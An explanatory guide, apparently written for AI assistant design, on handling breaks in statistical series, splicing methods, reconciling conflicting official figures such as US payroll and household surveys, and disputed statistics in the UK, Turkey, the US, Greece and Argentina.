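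According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), new PPPs, the new line and new survey data together raised the 2022 count by 125 million, though they did not all push it in the same direction. The count rose by 111 million in Sub-Saharan Africa and fell by 45 million in South Asia, where India had a new survey with different questions. The Bank also raised its line for lower-middle-income countries from $3.65 to $4.20, yet the number of people below it fell by 180 million. An assistant therefore can't tell from a higher poverty line whether the revised count went up or down.

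Mixing the two methods also distorts the long-run trend. The Bank previously estimated that 1.3 billion people escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022, and now estimates 1.5 billion. Subtracting the new count for 2022 from the old count for 1990 gives roughly 1.2 billion, which is lower than either estimate.

For India, the Bank went further and removed its estimates for 2015–16 to 2021–22 because they were not comparable with the new survey. Those figures still appear in older articles, and an assistant that finds one there may see no sign that the Bank has withdrawn it.

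### Police forces that stopped reporting

In 2021 the FBI replaced its nearly century-old national reporting system with one that records more detail about each incident (The Marshall Project, 2022). Many police forces had not switched. Only 11,794 of 18,806 agencies took part, according to CBS News, and CNN (2022) reported that the New York and Los Angeles police sent no data.

The coverage figures in the table, from ASIS International's *FBI Hate Crimes Report Plagued by Lack of Data*, show a 30% drop in the population covered, so any count of reported crimes was bound to fall. If the missing places were typical and nothing else had changed, recorded hate crimes would also have dropped by 30%. The drop could have been larger, because the missing places included large cities that had previously reported relatively high numbers. Chicago appeared in the data with zero hate crimes.

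The FBI also published national estimates that allow for missing agencies. In these estimates, violent crime fell 1% and murders rose 4.3% from 2020, but the FBI's *2021 Crime in the Nation* (2022) says the trends were not statistically significant. Fox News compared the estimate of 22,900 murders in 2021 with 16,425 in 2019, a rise of 39%. Murders may well have risen steeply, but the 39% is less exact than it looks because the 2019 figure came from the old system and the 2021 figure is an estimate made without data from the country's two largest cities.

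### How splicing works

When two series overlap for at least one period, anyone can join them. Call the overlap year t0. The *link factor* is

k = new(t0) / old(t0)

and the spliced value for any earlier year is k × old(t). Suppose an old series stands at 100 in 2018 and 110 in 2019, and a new one at 143 in 2019 and 150.15 in 2020. The link factor is 143 / 110 = 1.3.

| Year | Old series | New series | Spliced series |
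|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | | 130 |
| 2019 | 110 | 143 | 143 |
| 2020 | | 150.15 | 150.15 |

Growth in 2020 was 150.15 / 143 − 1, or 5%. Comparing the old value for 2019 with the new one for 2020 gives 150.15 / 110 − 1, or 36.5%. The false ratio is always the true ratio multiplied by the link factor, here 1.05 × 1.3 = 1.365. For India, the false ratio is 1.086 × 0.962 = 1.045, which gives the 4.5%.

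A break matters more when the change being measured is small. A factor of 0.962 roughly halves one year's growth of 8.6%. But if an economy doubled in ten years, the same factor would reduce growth from 100% to 92%, and an assistant could still say that the economy had roughly doubled.

Splicing works on index levels, not growth rates, so a statistician has to join the two price indices and then calculate annual rates from the joined index. Dividing Nigeria's 24.48% annual inflation rate by its 34.80% rate does not produce a link factor, because the rates describe different months. Joining the indices was difficult in Nigeria, where the bureau had added more than 400 products and removed over 200, as Vanguard reported.

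The choice of overlap period also affects the result. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a guide for statistical agencies, prefers a full year, because the prices of seasonal goods can be unusual or missing in a single month. In its worked example, annual inflation for April 2018 is 2.8% if the agency joins the series at December 2017 and 2.4% if it uses the new series for the whole of 2017. When the calculation is repeated across several changes of base, the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Linking of old and new indices* advises rounding only at the last step, because rounding errors would otherwise accumulate.

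### What splicing assumes

Multiplying every old value by 1.3 leaves the old growth rates unchanged, but it assumes that the old series was too low by the same proportion in every earlier year. The UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Backcasting* (2018), a draft guide to extending national accounts into the past, calls this "a strong assumption". Its example is a new source that reveals pay to casual workers that the old series missed. A constant factor raises every past year by the same proportion, even if casual work was once much rarer.

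India's press note gives old and new values for three years, so the assumption can be tested. The link factor for GDP at current prices was 0.971 in 2022–23 and 0.962 in both later years. If the ministry had published both values only for 2024–25, a splice would have put GDP for 2022–23, just two years earlier, at 258.7 trillion rupees, 1% below the ministry's recalculated figure of 261.2 trillion. The spliced figure for trade, hotels, transport and communication in that year would have been nearly 3% too high.

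A splice can also give roughly the right total but the wrong regional breakdown. The World Bank's count of poor people for 2022 rose by a factor of 838 / 713, or 1.18. Applying that factor to the old count for 1990, about 2.0 billion, gives about 2.4 billion, close to the recalculated figure of about 2.3 billion. But most of the increase for 1990 was in East Asia, especially China, while most of the increase for 2022 was in Sub-Saharan Africa. Applying regional factors from 2022 to the 1990 counts would therefore have placed many of the additional poor people in the wrong region.

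The main alternative is to phase the correction in from the old series' last benchmark, the year for which the agency had its fullest data. This assumes that the old series was right in that year and drifted afterwards. The correction factor t years after the benchmark is k^(t/T), where T is the number of years from the benchmark to the link. It goes from 1 at the benchmark to the full k at the link.

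Suppose the last benchmark of the example series was in 2014. The correction for 2018 is 1.3^(4/5), or 1.234, so the value for 2018 becomes 123.4 instead of 130. Growth in 2019 becomes 15.9% instead of 10%. Both versions have the same values for 2019 and 2020 but different values for earlier years.

*Mismeasuring Long Run Growth* (Prados de la Escosura, 2014) shows how much can depend on the method used to link old and new figures. In 2014 Nigeria raised its estimate of 2013 GDP by 89% when it moved its base year from 1990 to 2010. Multiplying all the earlier figures by a constant factor would also raise GDP for 1990 by 89% and leave growth rates unchanged. Phasing the correction in from 1990 would leave that year's GDP unchanged and add about 2.8 percentage points to growth in each year from then to 2013.

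Spain provides evidence against applying either method automatically. Prados de la Escosura chained constant factors back from the 2008 accounts and got a GDP for 1970 that was 24% higher than the direct estimate for that year. He doubts that statisticians with full data on prices and quantities could have missed so much. Phasing in also produced an odd result when Spain's statistical institute found 7.55% more jobs in 2000 than it had previously counted and spread the correction over the five years since 1995. De la Fuente (2009) points out in *A Mixed Splicing Procedure for Economic Time Series* that this implied output per worker had fallen, although the earlier official series showed a modest rise. Many of the missing jobs were part-time, and he thought it implausible that the undercount had begun only in 1995.

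De la Fuente proposes a compromise that uses a number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, for the share of the error that already existed in the benchmark year. In logarithms, the correction at time t is ln k × ρ^((T−t)/T), which grows faster as the link approaches. This pattern suits an error that comes from new industries the old survey missed. With ρ = 0.5, the value for 2018 in the example is 125.7, and growth in 2019 is 13.8%. He chose ρ = 0.9 for the Spanish jobs.

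Prados de la Escosura objects that any value of ρ is arbitrary. De la Fuente accepts that nobody can usually observe it, but replies that the standard methods also rely on a guess, only an unstated one. An assistant has even less basis for choosing ρ than a specialist on Spain. It can instead calculate both standard versions and treat them as a range. If growth of 10% or 15.9% would lead the user to the same conclusion, the assistant can give either figure. If not, it should give both or say that the question can't be settled from the data.

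### Why spliced parts may not add up

Suppose an economy has only farms and services. In the overlap year, the old series puts each at 50, for a total of 100, while the new one puts farms at 50 and services at 80, for a total of 130. The link factors are 1 for farms, 1.6 for services and 1.3 for the total. In an earlier year, the old series has farms at 60 and services at 20, for a total of 80. Multiplying each figure by its link factor gives 60 for farms, 32 for services and 104 for the total, but the spliced figures for farms and services add up to 92.

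The factor for the total reflects an economy that was half services, so it is too high for a year when services were only a quarter. Price indices have a similar problem because the weights change at the link. The IMF guide warns that components of the old index no longer combine to give the published total.

The UN handbook recommends splicing detailed series rather than totals, which gives a total of 92 in this example. Prados de la Escosura keeps the spliced total and spreads the gap over the components in proportion to their size. Both approaches make the table add up, but neither recovers what a statistician would have measured at the time. An assistant should avoid calculating shares from separately spliced series. Here, services are 31% of the spliced total but 35% of the sum of the spliced parts.

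### Which comparison to offer

The best choice is usually the agency's own *back-cast* series, which applies the new method to past years. The UN handbook argues that agencies should do this work because their staff know how they compiled the old data. The World Bank recalculated all its past figures, so an assistant can describe progress since 1990 entirely on the new basis. Nigeria's restated rates also allow a proper comparison. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), annual inflation fell from 18.97% in October 2025 to 14.06% in October 2026.

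A back-cast series may contain splices. India's ministry expects to publish a back-cast series by December 2026. It says that in the past it has recalculated figures as far back as the previous base year, which is now 2011–12, and spliced detailed series from there back to 1950–51. If it does so again, a comparison of growth in the 1990s and the 2020s will still mix methods, even though both numbers will come from the same official table.

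If no back-cast series exists, the assistant should compare two figures from the same method. The World Bank still offers estimates at 2017 PPPs for users who need continuity with older reports. For US crime, the Bureau of Justice Statistics described estimates for 2020 and 2021 that both use the new system. This was an improvement because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality*, the FBI had earlier said it would not compare 2021 with previous years at all. Figures from an old method eventually stop, so a comparison that relies on them may not reach the year the user cares about.

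The next option is splicing, which needs a published overlap and is safest close to the point where the series join. The assistant should say that it has joined the series and show the factor, so that a user can check or redo the calculation. For example: "The agency changed its method in 2019, so I multiplied the earlier figures by 1.3, the ratio of the new value to the old one for that year. On that basis, the series grew by about 15.5% between 2018 and 2020." The UN handbook warns that researchers who make their own splices will leave several versions of the historical data in circulation, and an assistant that spliced series for millions of users without telling them would make that much worse.

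Sometimes none of these is possible. The old and new series may not overlap, or the coverage may have changed in a way that a single factor can't correct. The assistant should then decline the comparison and explain why. If a user asks whether hate crimes fell in 2021, it could say, "You can't tell from the FBI's counts. They covered places with 306 million people in 2020 but only 215 million in 2021, when New York and Los Angeles were missing." Refusing without an explanation would be worse, because a user who already has both numbers will probably compare them anyway.

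As with revisions, an assistant checking an old article should judge it by the figure that was current when the article was published. For an article on global poverty from early 2025, that figure is 713 million.

### How to word a warning

An assistant has to notice a break before it can warn about one. Some databases flag breaks in a form that software can read, but often the only notice is in a press release or a footnote. A new reference year, such as "2024 = 100" in place of "2009 = 100", is a useful clue. The IMF guide observes that users tend to ask what has changed when they see a new reference year, but may not realise that the basket is new if the agency keeps the old year. Sometimes, though, an agency only rescales an index by dividing every value by the same number. This leaves growth rates unchanged, so no warning is necessary. Breaks are harder to spot in percentages, since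 nothing about 34.80% and 24.48% suggests that they come from different indices.

Two sentences are usually enough for a warning. One should say what changed, when, and which conclusion the user should not draw. The other should give the best comparison available. For Nigeria, an assistant could write:

"Nigeria changed how it calculates inflation in January 2025, so the drop from 34.8% to 24.5% does not show that inflation fell by ten points in a month. When both figures are calculated the same way, annual inflation fell from 18.97% in October 2025 to 14.06% in October 2026."

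For global poverty:

In June 2025, the World Bank raised its poverty line and added new data, which increased its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. This increase does not mean that more people became poor. The number fell by about 1.5 billion between 1990 and 2022 when measured the same way throughout.

These warnings contain specific facts, so a test can check whether a model's answer includes them. A vaguer caveat is much less useful. For example, Nairametrics reported that Nigeria's inflation in December 2025 was 19.65 points lower than a year earlier, "although under a revised base year". The 19.65 points are the gap between 34.80% on the 2009 base and 15.15% after two changes of method. Readers cannot tell from the caveat how much of the drop comes from the new methods.

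## Why do two official sources give different figures for the same thing?

On 4 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November and that the unemployment rate had fallen from 4.1% to 4.0%. The two figures seemed to conflict, although both were new and no method had changed. They come from two surveys that count different things. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quoted one economist who called the report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak".

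Users rarely say which source or definition they want. In his talk *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, IMF statistician Tebrake (2025) gives the example of someone who asks for growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries. His slides list 20 places to look and 11 indicators that might fit the request.

### Eight checks

An assistant that finds two figures for what looks like the same thing can make eight checks in order. Each rules out one reason the figures might differ without contradicting each other.

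1. Concept. Two quantities with similar names can look like rival estimates of one. Gross government debt is everything a government owes, for example, while net debt subtracts the financial assets it holds.
2. Population covered. A narrower count can look like a lower one, as when one source leaves out farm workers.
3. Unit and denominator. One count can produce two rates. The 6.9 million Americans unemployed in November were 4.0% of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) but only 2.5% of the population aged 16 and over.
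4. Calendar or fiscal period. Two sources can mean different twelve months by the same year. India's fiscal year 2025–26, for instance, ended in March 2026.
5. Seasonal adjustment. An ordinary seasonal swing can look like a disagreement. US payrolls for January 2026, for example, fell before adjustment and rose after it.
6. Annualised or plain rate. The same quarter's growth can look four times as fast in one source as in another.
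7. Vintage. An old figure and its replacement can look like a conflict between two sources.
8. Reported or modelled. A count of recorded cases can look like a bad estimate of all cases.

An assistant should check concept and coverage first, because figures that differ on either are not meant to match. It can often remove a difference in unit, period, adjustment or annualisation by arithmetic or by using another column of the same table.

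A difference in how two figures were produced explains the gap between them only if its effect is big enough. Seasonal adjustment usually moves the US unemployment rate by a few tenths of a point, so it could not explain why one source gives 4% and another 8%. If a gap remains after all eight checks, it may be sampling error, or the sources may really disagree, sometimes because somebody distrusted the official figure and made a rival one.

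### The November jobs report

| Check | 6,000 fewer jobs | 4.0% unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Jobs | People without work who are looking for it |
| Population covered | Employees outside farming | Civilians aged 16 and over, outside institutions such as prisons |
| Unit and denominator | Change in the number of jobs | Share of the labour force |
| Period | Pay period that includes the 12th | Usually the calendar week that includes the 12th |
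| Seasonal adjustment | Yes | Yes |
| Annualised | No | No |
| Vintage | First print | First print |
| Reported or modelled | Employers' reports, plus a model of business openings and closings | Interviews, weighted to match population estimates |

The job figure comes from the *payroll survey*, which asks employers how many people they paid. The unemployment rate comes from the *household survey*, which covers about 60,000 households and classifies each person aged 16 or over as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force.

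A nurse who works at two hospitals counts as one employed person in the household survey and as two jobs in the payroll survey. If she gives up one job, payroll employment falls by one and household employment stays the same. If a self-employed plumber closes his unincorporated business and joins a firm, payroll employment rises by one and household employment stays the same. An employee on unpaid leave counts as employed in the household survey but not in the payroll survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, workers furloughed for the whole week count as unemployed in the household survey even if they are paid, in which case the payroll survey still counts their jobs.

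The unemployment rate can also fall without anybody finding work. In the November household survey, the number of unemployed people fell by 200,000 but the number of employed people rose by only 22,000, so the labour force shrank by a net 178,000. If that many people had stayed in it and kept looking for work, the rate would have been about 4.13%, almost the same as October's 4.14%.

Rainey describes this as a fall for "the wrong reason", but the evidence that people gave up looking is weak. The Bureau's release shows that the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. The number who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them fell by 120,000.

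Rainey also reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. The two figures being compared use different population estimates, because the Bureau introduces new estimates into the household survey each year, generally with the January figures, and usually leaves earlier months unrevised. Some of the decline may therefore come from the new estimates, and an assistant should not present all of it as people leaving the workforce.

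### Comparing jobs with employed people

The household figure closest to the payroll change is the change in the number of employed people, which was +22,000 in November. The signs differ, but neither change is statistically significant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the threshold for a monthly change at about 122,000 in the payroll survey and about 650,000 in the household survey, which has a much smaller sample. In October, household employment rose by 463,000, while the first estimate of the payroll increase was 165,000. Even that gap of nearly 300,000 could easily be sampling error.

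For longer comparisons, the Bureau publishes an adjusted household series that comes closer to the payroll definition. The Bureau starts with everyone who is employed and subtracts farm workers, self-employed people without an incorporated business, unpaid family workers, private household workers (such as nannies) and employees on unpaid leave. It then adds one job for each nonfarm employee who holds more than one, and removes the seasonal pattern.

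Suppose a town has 100 employed people. Two work on farms, six are self-employed, one is on unpaid leave and five of the other employees have second jobs. The adjusted figure is 100 − 2 − 6 − 1 + 5 = 96. But if two of the second jobs are freelance work, employers have only 94 jobs on their payrolls. The Bureau acknowledges that its adjustment doesn't distinguish between kinds of second job. It also notes that some independent contractors are recorded as employees, which again makes the adjusted figure too high.

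The adjusted series tracks payrolls much better than the unadjusted one over the long run, but it can mislead in a single month. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, reports that the adjusted series fell noticeably in November while the ordinary household series was flat. Chinn suggests that leaving out the self-employed may explain the fall, which would mean that self-employment rose that month. The longer trend in self-employment is down, and Baker puts the unincorporated part 3.4% below its 2024 average, though he warns that the monthly data are highly erratic. An assistant can use the adjusted series to explain why the two surveys have diverged over several years, but not to decide which survey's November figure was right.

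### Growth rates that differ fourfold

US agencies usually state quarterly GDP growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth the economy would have in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. European agencies usually give the plain change from one quarter to the next. If q is the plain rate, the annualised rate is

(1 + q)⁴ − 1

so growth of 0.5% in a quarter becomes 1.005⁴ − 1, or about 2.0%. An American release and a European one can therefore give figures of 2.0% and 0.5% for economies that grew equally fast.

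In the second quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annualised rate of 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026), published on 30 October by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives euro area growth for the same quarter as 0.6%, but this is the change from the previous quarter, not an annualised rate. Measured the same way, US growth was only about 0.5%, so the euro area did at least as well, even though the published US figure is almost four times as large.

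The US economy grew faster than the euro area's in the third quarter, but the gap was much smaller than it looks from the published rates of 4.3% and 0.4%. The US rate is annualised, and growth over the quarter itself was about 1.1%, between two and three times the euro area's 0.4%. An assistant that compared the published rates directly would make US growth look nearly eleven times as fast.

Converting the annualised figure to a plain one is better than the reverse, because Eurostat rounds to one decimal place. Its 0.4% could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, which is 1.4% to 1.8% at an annual rate.

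An annualised rate also differs from growth over the past year. The euro area's third-quarter growth of 0.4% is about 1.6% annualised, but its GDP was only 1.3% higher than a year earlier because some earlier quarters were weaker. All three figures are correct, and an assistant should say which one it is giving.

Annualising also enlarges revisions. In November, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Without annualising, that 0.9-point revision is only about 0.2 points of quarterly growth, so an assistant needs to convert it before comparing it with a European revision.

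### Reported and modelled figures

A health ministry may publish the number of cases its clinics recorded, while an international body estimates how many there were in total. The estimate is often much larger, even if the ministry counted correctly.

Tuberculosis is a well-documented example. In its *Global Tuberculosis Report 2024*, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 10.8 million people fell ill with the disease in 2023, while national health services reported 8.2 million people as newly diagnosed that year. The WHO attributes the gap to people who were never diagnosed and people whose diagnosis was not reported to the national authorities.

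If a user asks how many people were diagnosed with tuberculosis, the reported figure is the answer. If the user asks how many people fell ill, the estimate is better because the reported figure is certain to be too low. An assistant could write: "The WHO estimates that about 10.8 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2023. Health services reported 8.2 million new diagnoses."

International bodies also use models to make countries comparable. For many countries, the World Bank's database has both national estimates of unemployment and a series that the International Labour Organization models to fill in missing years and allow for different definitions. For unemployment in one country, the national figure is usually the better choice, because local news and policy debates use it. For a ranking of countries, an assistant should take every figure from the modelled series, because a ranking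 that mixed the two would partly reflect differences in method.

A modelled figure needs more caution when it describes a country with little data. The estimate may be based mostly on what happened in similar countries, so it may not reflect a sudden local change. The bodies that produce these estimates usually publish a range around each one, and an assistant should include the range if it is wide enough to affect the answer.

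Few official figures come only from reported data. Even the US payroll count relies partly on a model of business openings and closings. An assistant doesn't need to mention the model every time it quotes the payroll figure, since it contributes to every monthly figure in the series.

### Why averaging does not help

Averaging two figures that count different things produces a number that counts neither, even if it looks like a fair compromise. For November's employment change, the average would be (−6,000 + 22,000) / 2, or a gain of 8,000, which is neither a number of jobs nor a number of people. When the plumber closes his business and joins a firm, payrolls rise by one and household employment doesn't change, so the average rises by half a job, though no half job exists. A user also wouldn't find the 8,000 in any official table.

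Government debt shows the same problem. In a case Tebrake describes, the IMF published figures of 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. Their average, about 110.4, is neither what the government owes nor what it owes after subtracting its assets. An earlier prompt had given him 117.1, which looks plausible because it also lies between the two official figures, but matches neither.

Averaging makes sense if both figures measure the same quantity and their errors are at least partly independent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis averages GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up what people and businesses earn from production. In principle the two totals are equal, because whatever a buyer spends on output is income for somebody, but in practice they differ because the Bureau compiles them largely from different data. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew by 4.3% and gross domestic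 income by 4.4%, and the Bureau published an average of 4.4%. If two measures had independent errors of equal size, averaging them would reduce the typical error by about 29%.

Forecasters sometimes combine the two employment surveys. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Econbrowser, used both to estimate that the underlying pace of US job growth is 35,000 a month. The estimate is reasonable to make, but it is the bank's judgement about a trend, so an assistant that quotes it should name the bank and not call it the official figure.

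### One figure or two

Most users who ask a simple question want one number and would find an explanation of the differences between two surveys tiresome. An assistant can usually give one figure and name its source, as in "US employers cut about 6,000 jobs in November, according to the Labor Department's payroll survey." A user who later sees +22,000 can then use the source to find out why the numbers differ.

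The wording of a question often determines which source to use. The official unemployment rate comes from the household survey, while the payroll survey is the better default for monthly job growth because its margin of error is smaller. When the wording leaves the choice open, developers should set a default source for each common indicator in advance, just as a benchmark can tie each indicator to one source. Deciding in advance reduces the risk of political bias, as it does with thresholds for mentioning revisions.

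Two figures are necessary if relying on one would change the user's conclusion. Suppose someone asks whether the US job market got worse in November. Giving only the 6,000 lost jobs suggests that it did, and giving only the 4.0% suggests that it improved. An assistant could say:

"It's hard to tell from one month. Employers reported 6,000 fewer jobs, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero. Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, mostly because the labour force shrank, not because more people found work."

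## How should an assistant treat official figures whose honesty or soundness is disputed?

The two US job surveys give different figures because they count different things, and both can be right. In other disputes, somebody claims that an official figure is bad, either because the agency measured something poorly (soundness) or because somebody changed the result (honesty). People often treat evidence of one problem as proof of the other. For example, a large revision may show that a first estimate was poor, but it doesn't show that anyone faked it.

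### The UK: an agency that doubts its own survey

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates the UK's unemployment rate from its Labour Force Survey. The survey's response rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. In November 2023 the Office for Statistics Regulation removed the estimates' accredited status, which its *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) attributes to concerns about quality.

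The worry here is that the people who answer the survey differ from those who don't; nobody alleges dishonesty. Suppose 5% of the labour force is unemployed, and 13% of people with jobs answer the survey but only 10% of the unemployed do. The survey's estimate of unemployment would then be 3.9%. Doubling the sample would give the same estimate with a narrower margin of error. Statisticians can weight the answers by age and region, but this helps only as far as age and region explain who answers.

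The number of responses to the Labour Force Survey has largely recovered. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026), which summarises ONS figures, gives 77,927 for the last quarter of 2025. That is up from about 44,000 at the low point in 2023 but still 7% below late 2019. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publishes update on ONS's Labour Force Survey and its transformation* confirms that UK-level estimates have become more precise. But the survey is still labelled "official statistics in development", and the regulator still lists representativeness as a problem.

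The ONS recommends reading the survey alongside payroll tax records and the count of people claiming unemployment benefits. Neither can replace the survey, because many people without work claim no benefits. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that the survey remains the main source for the unemployment rate, so an assistant should give the survey's figure and add the warning if the user is relying on a small change. It should also check the survey's current status, because the ONS aims to move its headline figures to a new survey in 2027 and the warning may then be out of date.

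### Turkey: a rival estimate

Turkey's statistical institute, TurkStat, put annual inflation at 30.08% in November 2026, while ENAG, a group of independent economists, put it at 44.57% (Euronews, *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon*, 2026). A year earlier the gap was wider, with TurkStat at 31.1% and ENAG at 56.82% (AFP, 2025).

Gaps like these compound. Goods that cost 100 lira in November 2024 cost about 170 lira two years later by TurkStat's figures and about 227 by ENAG's. A difference that large should be visible in old receipts and price lists, so outsiders could in principle find out which figure is closer.

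In 2022 TurkStat, Turkey's statistics institute, stopped publishing the average prices of individual items, which outsiders had used to check its inflation index. President Erdoğan had dismissed the institute's head that January, soon after it reported the highest inflation in 19 years. The journalist Nazli (2025) writes in *Turkey posts official November monthly inflation at below 1%* that it is "not advisable to plan, price or draw inferences" from the institute's data.

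ENAG may have chosen its prices or weights badly, so reasons to doubt TurkStat are not evidence that ENAG is right. A third measure, from the Istanbul Chamber of Commerce, stood at 38.28% in November 2025, between the other two (Daily Sabah's *Istanbul monthly inflation rose 1.19% in November* (2025)), but it covers only Istanbul, which has about a fifth of the population. TurkStat also changed its basket and the source of its weights in January 2026 (Trading Economics' *Turkey Inflation Rate at 4-Year Low* (2026)), so the new method could explain part of the narrowing of the gap since 2025.

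For some questions the dispute doesn't matter. The legal ceiling on rent increases in December 2026 was 31.13%, the twelve-month average of the official inflation rate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s annual inflation at 30.08 percent*. A tenant who asks how much the landlord may charge needs that number, even if she is sure prices rose faster. If she asks how fast prices are rising, the assistant should give both the official and unofficial estimates and explain that many economists distrust the official one.

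### The US: an accusation after a revision

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised down its job figures for May and June. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, over the revisions that day and wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", The Dispatch reported.

The White House set out a longer case the same day in *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025). It argued that under McEntarfer the Bureau repeatedly published optimistic job numbers and quietly lowered them later, and that the optimistic numbers had helped the Federal Reserve justify high interest rates. It cited the preliminary benchmark revision of −818,000 for March 2024 and several leaks. When the next preliminary revision was even larger, the White House's *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right — Again* (2025)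 called it the largest on record. (The final version was smaller than the 2009 cut.)

Much of this is accurate. The revisions were large, and an audit confirmed the leaks. *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Finds BLS Reduced Risk* (2026) reports that in May 2024, 72 internet service providers could see inflation data before its release. That August, during a delay, staff gave the benchmark figures by phone and email to people who asked. Such early access is unfair to everyone else, but it doesn't change the figures. The auditors found that the Bureau had since improved its controls.

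The evidence for rigging is much weaker. Trump wrote that the Bureau had cut its jobs count by over 818,000 "on November 15, 2024, right after the Election". But the White House's own list quotes press coverage of that revision from August 2024. The Bureau published the revision about eleven weeks before the election, when it embarrassed a Democratic administration.

Later data also count against the accusation. If the Bureau had lowered the figures to hurt Trump, better information should have raised them. Instead, later revisions turned June's small gain into a loss. The preliminary benchmark revision that Baker reported in August 2026 was also slightly negative, so the survey had still overstated job growth over the year that included the disputed months.

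Trump also did not explain how McEntarfer could have manipulated the numbers. William Beach, whom he had chosen as commissioner in his first term, said that the commissioner first sees the numbers on the Wednesday before publication, after staff have locked them into the computer system (Common Dreams (2025)). He called the accusation "just not possible" in The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner*. Beach and another former commissioner, Erica Groshen, co-chair the Friends of BLS, which described the charge as baseless in a statement. COPAFS, an association of statistics users and professional societies, endorses that statement in *Removal of BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*.

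Former commissioners have a reputation to protect, and others can check their account of the procedure, so it is stronger evidence than their praise for the staff. Groshen's version is also more cautious than Beach's. According to a press report excerpted in Briefly's *Reliability of jobs data*, she and other experts said a commissioner could not meddle "at least not in the short run and not without anyone's noticing." That does not rule out slower damage, such as replacing staff or cutting the budget.

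*Federal Statistics* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the figures are sound. It found that the Bureau met its targets for revisions from 2020 to 2025, though it had relaxed one during the pandemic. All 14 outside experts the auditors interviewed said the methods follow accepted practice, and 12 agreed that the accuracy is acceptable. The targets are fairly loose, since a monthly revision passes if it is within 0.1 percentage points, or about 160,000 jobs, and the Bureau may miss that target two months a year. The audit also found that the share of employers answering the survey fell from 62% to 42% in ten years, and that the Bureau had not published its studies of how this affects the job count.

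The revisions continued under Trump's own commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, who told senators in June 2026 that he had never believed the Bureau of Labor Statistics was faking its data (Miami Herald, *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*, 2026). The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August, hours after the Bureau published its largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal (Mutikani, 2026). On 4 December, under Matsumoto, the Bureau cut its job estimates for September and October by another 78,000 (Rosenberg, *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November*, 2026).

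Mutikani writes that no evidence of manipulation has emerged, but she describes threats to the Bureau's future work. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and the administration wants to make tens of thousands of federal employees easier to dismiss. Groshen fears those employees will include statisticians. An assistant can report these risks without suggesting that anyone has altered the figures.

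### Greece: a statistician on trial

Greece's deficit figures were unreliable before 2010. Amstat News' *ASA, International Community Continue to Decry Georgiou Persecution* quotes the complaint of Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the euro area's finance ministers: "The game is over; we need serious statistical data." Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the IMF, took over Greece's new statistics agency, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November the agency raised its estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of GDP.

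Prosecutors accused Andreas Georgiou, former president of the Greek statistics agency ELSTAT, of inflating the deficit figures, which some politicians blamed for deeper spending cuts. European institutions had validated the figures. In 2017 a European Commission spokeswoman expressed "full confidence in the accuracy and reliability" of ELSTAT's data from 2010 on, Courthouse News reported. A Greek appeals council cleared him of the main charge for the third time in 2019, according to a sympathetic column by the economist Xafa (2025), *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*.

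A court still convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a suspended two-year sentence because he hadn't put the corrected figures to a vote of the agency's board. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) argues that he was following the European code of practice on professional independence. Another court found him liable for "simple slander", which in Greece can cover true statements that damage somebody's reputation. Amstat News (2023) reported that the Greek Supreme Court annulled that decision in May 2023.

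In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had violated Andreas Georgiou's right to a fair trial in the breach-of-duty case. The Greek Supreme Court later agreed to reopen that case and set a hearing for 19 September 2025, according to the American Statistical Association (2025). On 1 October, Xafa wrote that the affair seemed to be nearing its end.

An assistant that searches for this case might find an accurate headline about a Greek statistics chief convicted over deficit data and conclude that he falsified the data. It needs to check what the court decided and to separate the figures published before Georgiou arrived from the ones he corrected. The claim that "Greece falsified its deficit" is broadly right about the earlier figures but wrong about the corrected ones.

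### Argentina: false figures

In early 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. Reported inflation soon fell far below outside estimates. INDEC reported 10.8% inflation for 2012, while private estimates averaged 25.6%. Opposition members of Congress published that average because the government had fined economists for publishing their own figures. The government had a financial motive to report low inflation, since doing so reduced what it owed on its inflation-linked bonds.

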